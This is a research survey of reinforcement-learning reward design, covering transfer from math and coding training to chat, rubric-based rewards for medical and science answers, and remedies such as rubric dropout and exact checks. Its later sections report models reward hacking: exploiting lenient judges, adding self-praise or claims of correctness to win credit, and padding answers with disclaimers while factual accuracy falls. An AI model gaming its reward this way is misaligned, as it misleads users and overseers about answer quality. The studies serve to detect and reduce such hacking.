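- **Web** prompts are questions that Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected for *General-Reasoner*, mostly about science and engineering.
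- **Chat** prompts are open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of them concern mathematics or statistics.

The reward comes from either a verifier or a reward model (RM). The verifier compares the final answer with a reference answer. It is a program for Math prompts and a small language model for Web prompts. The reward model has eight billion parameters and does not use a reference answer. Math-RLVR means Math prompts with a verifier, and Math-RM means the same prompts with the reward model. There is no Chat run with a verifier, because chat requests have no reference answers.

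In the table, the MATH500 and HumanEval (short programming problems) columns show the percentage of problems solved. The other two columns show win rates, judged by Qwen2-72B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 compares the model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for length, while Arena-Hard compares them with an older GPT-4's.

| | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
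| Starting model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH500, the five trained models scored within about two points of one another. Chat-RM's training included very little mathematics and no reference answers, yet it solved only three fewer of the 500 problems than Math-RLVR. Training with the verifier had a clearer advantage on the harder AIME problems, where Math-RLVR scored 14.3% and Chat-RM scored 11.7%.

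The open-ended scores differ far more. On Math prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model adds 4.4 points on AlpacaEval, and then replacing the Math prompts with Chat prompts adds 26.9 more. On Web prompts, the same change of reward adds 12.7. The reward model therefore makes more difference when the prompts allow more varied answers. Solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are right, so they give a reward model fewer differences to score than replies to a request for travel advice do.

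Yin and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric, in that progress on checkable tasks depends little on the prompts or the reward, while progress on open-ended requests requires a reward model and increases with the share of open-ended prompts. More checkable questions don't seem to be a substitute. The four-billion-parameter General-Reasoner model trained on 46 times as many prompts, with a verifier, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval, about the same as Math-RLVR.

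"Requires" is too strong for the main results, since Math-RLVR raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9 without a reward model. But much of that rise may be specific to a model that had never learned to act as an assistant.

### The effect of starting from a base model

About a quarter of the starting model's Arena-Hard answers reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with only 3.2% after Math-RLVR. A model can learn to finish its answers by training on mathematics problems as well as on chat, and a judge will probably prefer a finished answer whatever the subject.

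A smaller experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, supports this explanation. Math-RLVR raised its AlpacaEval score from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2, while Chat-RM raised them to 35.1 and 45.9. These figures are probably a better guide for improving an existing assistant than the 25-point gain on Qwen. Llama also improved less than Qwen in mathematics, from 43.6% to 46.8% on MATH500, so it had less improvement to transfer.

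Format also affects the checkable scores. Math-RLVR solved 7.3% of the HumanEval problems after one pass through the prompts and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues say that the early scores mostly reflect how quickly each run learned the response format. They attribute the MATH500 gains to better reasoning, because reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% while format errors were rare throughout. However, they counted answers that repeated the same text over and over as reasoning errors, so less repetition could explain part of the fall.

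The experiment also lacks a run with random rewards, which have improved another Qwen model's mathematics. Chat-RM may therefore have improved at mathematics because many kinds of training bring out an ability that Qwen already has. Yin and colleagues suggest instead that the reward model may have learned something about correctness from its preference data. The results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

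The same asymmetry appeared with Qwen3-8B-Base, where AlpacaEval reached 35.6 with Math-RLVR and 63.6 with Chat-RM. All three models are small by current standards.

### Length, style and the choice of judge

Chat-RM's median AlpacaEval answer has 729 tokens, compared with about 440 for the models trained with a verifier. Judges often favour long answers, so length could contribute to Chat-RM's lead. Correcting for length reduces its lead over Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval from 38.0 points to 31.3. On Arena-Hard, correcting for both length and formatting reduces the lead only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

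A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the models in the same order but gave lower scores. Chat-RM's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 and Math-RLVR's from 29.9 to 8.9, so Chat-RM's lead shrank to 13.0 points. Training with two smaller reward models from the same family produced AlpacaEval scores of about 54. There is therefore good evidence that Chat-RM does better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because it varies with the judge and the reward model.

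These corrections can't remove every bias that the reward model and the judges may share. If both favour confident wording, for example, training on the reward model will raise the judges' scores, and correcting for length and formatting won't remove that increase.

### Mixed and sequential training

Yin and colleagues also tried to get the benefits of both kinds of training in two ways. Mixed runs used half Math and half Chat prompts, and sequential runs completed one kind of training before starting the other.

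| | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, reward model for both halves | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier for Math and reward model for Chat | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math-RLVR, then Chat-RM | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat-RM, then Math-RLVR | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Replacing half the Math prompts with Chat prompts hardly lowered math performance and recovered most of Chat-RM's open-ended score. Using a verifier for the Math half raised MATH500 by 2.4 points, but this is barely more than chance could produce, since the score changed by 2.0 points when the researchers repeated the run that used only the reward model.

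Training on mathematics first gave the highest MATH500 score of the four-billion-parameter runs, but sequential runs had twice as much training as the others, so the order may not be the reason. Training on mathematics after chat lowered AlpacaEval from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on Web questions with a verifier after chat lowered it only to 60.4. Narrower later training seems to undo more of what the model learned from chat.

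### Transfer from one checkable task to another

Evidence of transfer is stronger when the new tasks are closer to the training tasks. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks. The reward was the share of requested checks that the model's work passed, but it dropped to zero if the work broke any test of existing behaviour. For example, work that met 3 of 12 requirements scored 0.25 if it broke none of those tests.

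The trained model scored higher on all six outside benchmarks. "Agent software" here means the program that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

| Benchmark | Difference from the training tasks | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new agent software | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% |
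| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks with internet access | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new agent software | 5.0% | 25.0% |

The largest gain, 20.0 points, came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. Neither that gain nor the 4.7-point gain on SWE-Bench Pro is statistically significant on its own, but the improvement across the benchmarks as a group is. The researchers ran most of the tests once. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

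Mehta and colleagues also read pairs of attempts in which only the trained model had succeeded. In one pair, where the specification had 20 requirements, the original model put two functions in the wrong place and failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed them all. They conclude that the model learned to finish its work and check it against the specification. This habit could be useful for factual answers too, but a coding model can find its mistakes by running tests, while a model answering from memory has no equivalent check.

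All of this transfer is within programming. *General-Reasoner* goes further, from mathematics to subjects such as physics, finance and history. Ma and colleagues collected about 230,000 questions with short reference answers from the web. They also trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters to recognise equivalent answers. For instance, if the reference is 4.9 J, the verifier accepts 4.9 N·m, the same amount of energy, but a rule-based program rejects it.

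Of 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini had judged correct, the rule-based program accepted 22.2% and the trained verifier 78.7%. This comparison favours the verifier, which had learned from Gemini's verdicts, and doesn't measure how often either one accepts a wrong answer. Using the trained verifier made surprisingly little difference to training. After 120 steps, the model trained with it scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, compared with 58.1% for the model trained with the rules.

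*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) warns that a model used as a verifier can be vulnerable to reward hacking. It proposes dropping the verifier and training the language model to make the reference answer more probable. This method still requires a reference answer, so it doesn't extend to requests that have none.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, training on the mathematics questions alone produced much of the improvement in other subjects. Their seven-billion-parameter model rose from 47.7% to 56.9% on MMLU-Pro with mathematics only, and to 58.9% with all the questions. Broader training mattered more on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, where the score rose from 26.7% to 29.8% with mathematics only and to 34.2% with all the questions.

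Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that transfer also depends on the training method. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 math problems, using either GRPO with a reward for correct answers or supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a larger model's solutions. Each figure is an average over four tests.

| | Before training | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
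| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, medicine, code and planning | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores average 51.0.)

SFT improved mathematics almost as much as GRPO did, but it badly damaged performance on simpler tasks. Huan and colleagues found that SFT had changed the model's word choices much more than GRPO had. When asked for a resignation email, for example, the SFT model filled its output with words like "Wait" and "Hmm". GRPO trains the model on its own answers, so it is less likely to change how the model writes.

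Some of the apparent transfer again probably comes from format. Both methods raised one planning test from 10.7% to more than 65%, a gain that is hard to explain by anything learned from mathematics. Without that test, the score in the second row rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with GRPO and only to 37.5 with SFT.

The researchers also compared released models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning generally kept or improved their other abilities. One exception was DAPO-Qwen-32B, which got slightly worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Yao and colleagues found that the same model also lost accuracy on short factual questions.

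Mathematics may not be the best subject to start from. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, trained small models on one of six checkable domains at a time and measured the effect on the others. Mathematics was among the domains that transferred least. Training on it raised accuracy on simulation problems by 5.0 points, while the same amount of training on questions about tables raised it by 14.6.

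### Better-rated answers and true answers

None of these experiments measures whether the claims in a model's open-ended answers are true. The AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard judges compare two answers without looking anything up, so they can miss a wrong date. Training on a judge's ratings can even make answers less accurate, as the Binary RAR paper reports.

We therefore can't tell from Chat-RM's higher win rate whether it makes more or fewer factual errors than Math-RLVR. Its typical answer is about two thirds longer, so if both models make claims at the same rate for a given length and with the same precision, it also contains about two thirds more false claims.

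GPQA, a graduate-level science test, is the closest thing to a factual test in Yin and colleagues' work. The score stayed at 43.4% with Math-RLVR, fell to 38.9% with Web-RLVR and rose to 49.0% with Chat-RM. But the version they used has only 198 questions, and the scores were unstable. Web-RLVR reached 53.5% after five passes before falling to 38.9%, and Chat-RM scored about 42% with either of the smaller reward models. The questions are also multiple choice, so they can't show whether a model invents details or admits that it doesn't know.

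Huan and colleagues found that GRPO raised the score on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination in text it is given, from 35.7% to 40.7%. This gain is compatible with the loss of truthfulness in FARCA's mathematics-only runs, because recognising someone else's false statement is a different task from avoiding one's own, and the low scores suggest that many responses were unreadable.

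Yin and colleagues could test this directly by giving their existing models (Math-RLVR, Chat-RM and the starting model) the same fact-seeking requests and counting the supported and unsupported claims in each answer. They could also ask short questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, to see whether either kind of training had made the model guess more.

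## Rubrics and judge models where no answer key exists

A reward model can score an answer to almost any request, but its single number doesn't show what the answer got right. Hoping to get closer to a verifiable reward, researchers working on medicine, science and writing have split "a good answer" into a rubric of separate criteria. They have a judge model mark each criterion, then add up the weights of those the answer meets. The coverage rubrics for long factual answers work similarly, but the rubrics for medicine, science and writing can also include tone, safety warnings and mistakes to avoid.

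### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. For each question, GPT-4o or o3-mini read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelled Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

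Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. The rubric below is invented, but it uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues give to each label.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Says that a doctor must see the baby today | Essential | 1.0 |
| Lists warning signs, such as trouble breathing | Important | 0.7 |
| Suggests offering feeds more often | Optional | 0.3 |
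| Says that aspirin is safe for the baby | Pitfall | −0.9 |

The last criterion describes a dangerous falsehood, because aspirin can lead to Reye's syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal illness, in children. If *g* is 1 when a criterion's description fits the answer and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w>0} w\,g \;+\; \sum_{w<0} |w|\,(1-g)}{\sum |w|}$$

An answer therefore gets 0.9 of the 2.9 available points just for not calling aspirin safe. (Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by wording pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation".)

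| Answer | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: sends the baby to a doctor and says nothing else | 1.0 + 0.9 | 0.66 |
| B: gives warning signs and feeding advice but never mentions a doctor | 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 0.66 |
| C: gives all the right advice but says that aspirin is safe | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 | 0.69 |
| D: gives all the right advice and doesn't mention aspirin | 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 | 1.00 |

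A and B tie, although B leaves out the most important advice. C scores higher than both, so training on a GRPO group of only A, B and C would reinforce C, the answer with the dangerous falsehood. C would score below A only if the pitfall had a weight above 1.0. The rubric also has no criterion for other falsehoods, so a wrong dose of paracetamol would not lower an answer's score.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one rating from 1 to 10. The judge could then treat the advice on aspirin as disqualifying, but the reward would no longer show how the judge had weighed the criteria. This method did best overall. Compared with training on a judge's ratings without a rubric, it led to scores up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA.

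In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
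| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement came from the reference answer. Showing it to the judge raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning it into a rubric added another 4.2. A rubric written without the reference answer did no better than a rating from a judge that had seen it. The method therefore works best when someone has already written a good answer, though it doesn't need an exact answer key.

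GPT-4o-mini judged answers both in training and in the main HealthBench evaluation, so part of the HealthBench gain could come from answers that suit this particular judge. The smaller gain on GPQA is easier to trust because its questions are multiple choice.

### Credit for criteria that the answer doesn't meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, including Gunjal, tested how easily a model can exploit such a reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which they call the verifier. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same criteria, but their marks were not used in training.

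On the starting model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both. The panel can be wrong. On a separate set of answers marked by human experts, its members matched the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

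| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

Training larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini produced about the same rise.

These shares can increase partly because real improvements become rarer as training goes on, so the panel's overall scores are a useful second measure. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier in medicine, the panel's average score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising. The HealthBench score, graded by a separate judge, rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, it was 31.6% at step 450. By these measures, training with even the weak verifier improved the model, but part of the gain was lost in the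 second half of training.

A language model sorted 53,447 cases of wrong credit into three kinds. Applied to the baby with a fever, they would look like this:

- The criterion asks for a same-day visit and the reason for it, and the verifier gives credit for the visit alone. Partial matches like this made up 36% of cases.
- The answer says "keep a close eye on her", and the verifier infers advice to see a doctor. Credit for something unstated made up 35%.
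- The criterion asks for fast breathing as a warning sign, and the verifier accepts a general remark about breathing. Loose matches made up 29%.

GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without a panel, when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what rubrics usually ask for, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt, about twice the trained model's best score without the rubric. Much of what the model lacked was therefore knowledge of what to include, rather than the ability to write it.

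### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Even an accurate verifier can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel of three judges compared the trained and starting models' answers to 500 questions, once with the rubric and once without it. Of the 432 questions with no tie in either comparison, the panel preferred the trained model on 373 (86%) with the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 355 (82%) without it. The paper's text gives 85.8% and 78.4%, perhaps because it treats ties differently.

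The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

On this scale, 5 for factual correctness means one or two minor errors and 3 means three or four wrong claims, so the decline corresponds to roughly one more error per answer. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which probably explains much of the decline. When the researchers compared answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more of the content criteria contained more claims and more wrong claims, but the share of claims that were wrong was almost unrelated to the number of criteria met. Rewarding detail had a similar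 effect on Meta's factual reasoning model.

The judges without the rubric had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The rubrics gave the model almost the opposite incentive, because about 90% of their weight was for things an answer should contain and less than 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its score for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and a model can add a disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

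HealthBench's physicians gave more weight to avoiding faults (22.5%). In 33% of comparisons on HealthBench questions, the panel preferred the trained model when judging with the rubric but the starting model when judging without it, compared with 70% on the researchers' own questions. The rating for factual correctness still fell from 4.78 to 4.36.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion, which is also why A and B tied in the fever example. After Qwen3-4B was trained on medical rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6% to 32.1%. On separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, its score fell from 54.1% to 26.0%. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, fell by 2.6 points. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied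 with more than 10,000 characters and failed both the physicians' criteria for that case.

The paper's remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a condition that cancels the credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0% to 36.8% without lowering the HealthBench score, but the untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1%.

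Results were better on writing tasks, where two judges without a rubric almost never preferred the starting model. These tasks usually involve fewer facts to get wrong, and no urgent advice that extra text could make harder to find.

A rising total score can also hide a decline in one quality. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* that some parts of a rubric score fell consistently as the total rose. They compare answers on each quality separately before combining the results, and report more stable improvements in chat, science and medicine.

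### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at each step. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria within a step, so GRPO can still compare them.

On average, this doesn't change which answers the reward favours. It adds noise, mostly for answers that lead because of a single criterion. Yang and colleagues think this slows the learning of shortcuts, but they present the idea only as an intuition.

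GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model every 20 steps on two other sets of questions. HealthBench-Hard contains difficult medical conversations, and ResearchQA contains questions about research in many fields. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

| | HealthBench-Hard: best | HealthBench-Hard: steps 400–600 | ResearchQA: best | ResearchQA: steps 400–600 |
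|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% dropout | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% dropout | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

With 50% dropout, late scores were 2.0 points higher in medicine and 7.0 points higher in science. Dropout reduced the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. The best scores were similar in all the runs, so a developer who occasionally scored the model with a stronger judge and kept the best version would do better without dropout than one who used dropout and trained to the end.

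Rubrics often contain near-duplicate criteria, which weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are left out only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results further. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most produced a late HealthBench-Hard score of 27.0%, lower than with no change.

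Rubric Dropout leaves the criteria themselves as they are. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defects in a rubric before training begins.

### Exact checks before a judge's marks

Some criteria have exact answers even when the whole task doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) check those criteria with a program and leave the rest to a judge model. They tested this method, RLR³, only on questions about images.

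Suppose a photograph shows a clock at 10:45. A language model extracts the time given in the answer without seeing the photograph or the correct time, so it is less likely to fill in a time that the answer never stated. A program then compares the extracted time with 10:45. An answer that clearly fails an essential criterion gets no reward, however well it does on the others. Under this rule, answer B in the fever example would score 0 instead of tying with A.

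The starting model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks. After training on each of three datasets, it averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 with RLR³, and 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 with ordinary RLVR. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exact checks, because RLVR had no rubric.

In a separate test, Yu and colleagues wrote faulty answers and measured how often the scoring model wrongly gave credit. The exact checks lowered this rate from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 21.2% to 18.0% for answers designed to fool the scoring model. Even a small rate of false credit matters, because a model in training that finds such an answer can earn the reward for it repeatedly.

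### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a testbed with a known bias, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The reward is a judge's usual score, plus 0.5 if the answer has a planted feature. The four features are particular words, a phrase of blessing, a set format and praise for the answer itself.

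The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical conversations and on instruction following, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bias, and the total reward kept rising while the judge's usual score stalled or fell. This began between step 68 (blessings in medical answers) and step 478 (self-praise in instruction following).

Models exploited a feature sooner if it tended to appear in good answers early in training. Self-praise was more common in worse answers, so models took longest to exploit it, but it did the most damage. The HealthBench score was 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training with a judge that had no planted bias, and 36.1% after training with a judge that rewarded self-praise.

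Models also find this exploit when nobody has planted it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained rubric credit by claiming to be correct. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full rubric marks for 41% of prompts, so GRPO had no differences in rubric score to learn from on those prompts. As a safeguard, the paper's revised judge must quote text from the answer to support each criterion about content.

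Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads training logs and estimates when exploitation began, without seeing the planted bonus. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors, which looked at each step on its own, missed three of the six cases.

### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* introduces VeriFree, which, like the similar method RLPR, uses neither rubrics nor a judge. Both methods reward reasoning that makes a reference answer more probable. Suppose the question is which vitamin prevents scurvy and the reference answer is "vitamin C". The model writes out its reasoning, and a program reads the probability that the model then gives to "vitamin C". Reasoning that leads to a probability of 0.9 gets a higher reward than reasoning that leads to 0.2. No judge has to decide whether "ascorbic acid"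 means the same as "vitamin C", because the model's own answer isn't scored.

The reward depends entirely on the reference answer, so a wrong reference would reward reasoning that leads to the wrong answer. The approach also suits short answers best. If a model gives each word of a 200-word reference a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole text is about 10⁻⁶⁰. RLPR avoids such tiny numbers by averaging the probabilities of the individual tokens. But good advice about a feverish baby can take many forms, and the reward would still favour reasoning that leads to the reference's wording.

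### Facts and judgement in a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort almost 13,000 criteria by what the judge has to check. Some concern facts that someone could look up.

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | What a source could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact, such as how blood changes in pregnancy | 49.4% | The fact itself, before training |
| A list, such as three symptoms of a disease | 17.9% | Each item in the list |
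| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | Nothing |
| A safety warning, such as advice to see a doctor | 8.4% | Whether the warning is medically sound |
| Clear, suitable style | 11.3% | Nothing |
| No false statements | 3.6% | Every checkable claim in the answer |
| Absence of a named fault, such as invented eligibility rules | 5.0% | Often, whether the fault is present |

(The other 1.1% fitted no category.)

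A claim checker could confirm a specific fact once, before training, so that the judge only has to recognise it in the answer. But a criterion based on that fact leaves the rest of the answer unchecked. Only the criteria that require no false statements cover the whole answer, and in these experiments the judge received no documents to check it against. A claim checker could check the whole answer, although it would also make errors.

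Other criteria depend on judgement however good the evidence is. Medical sources can show whether aspirin is safe for a two-month-old, but it takes judgement to decide whether the advice to see a doctor stands out clearly enough, or whether that advice should count for 1.0 when a list of warning signs counts for 0.7.
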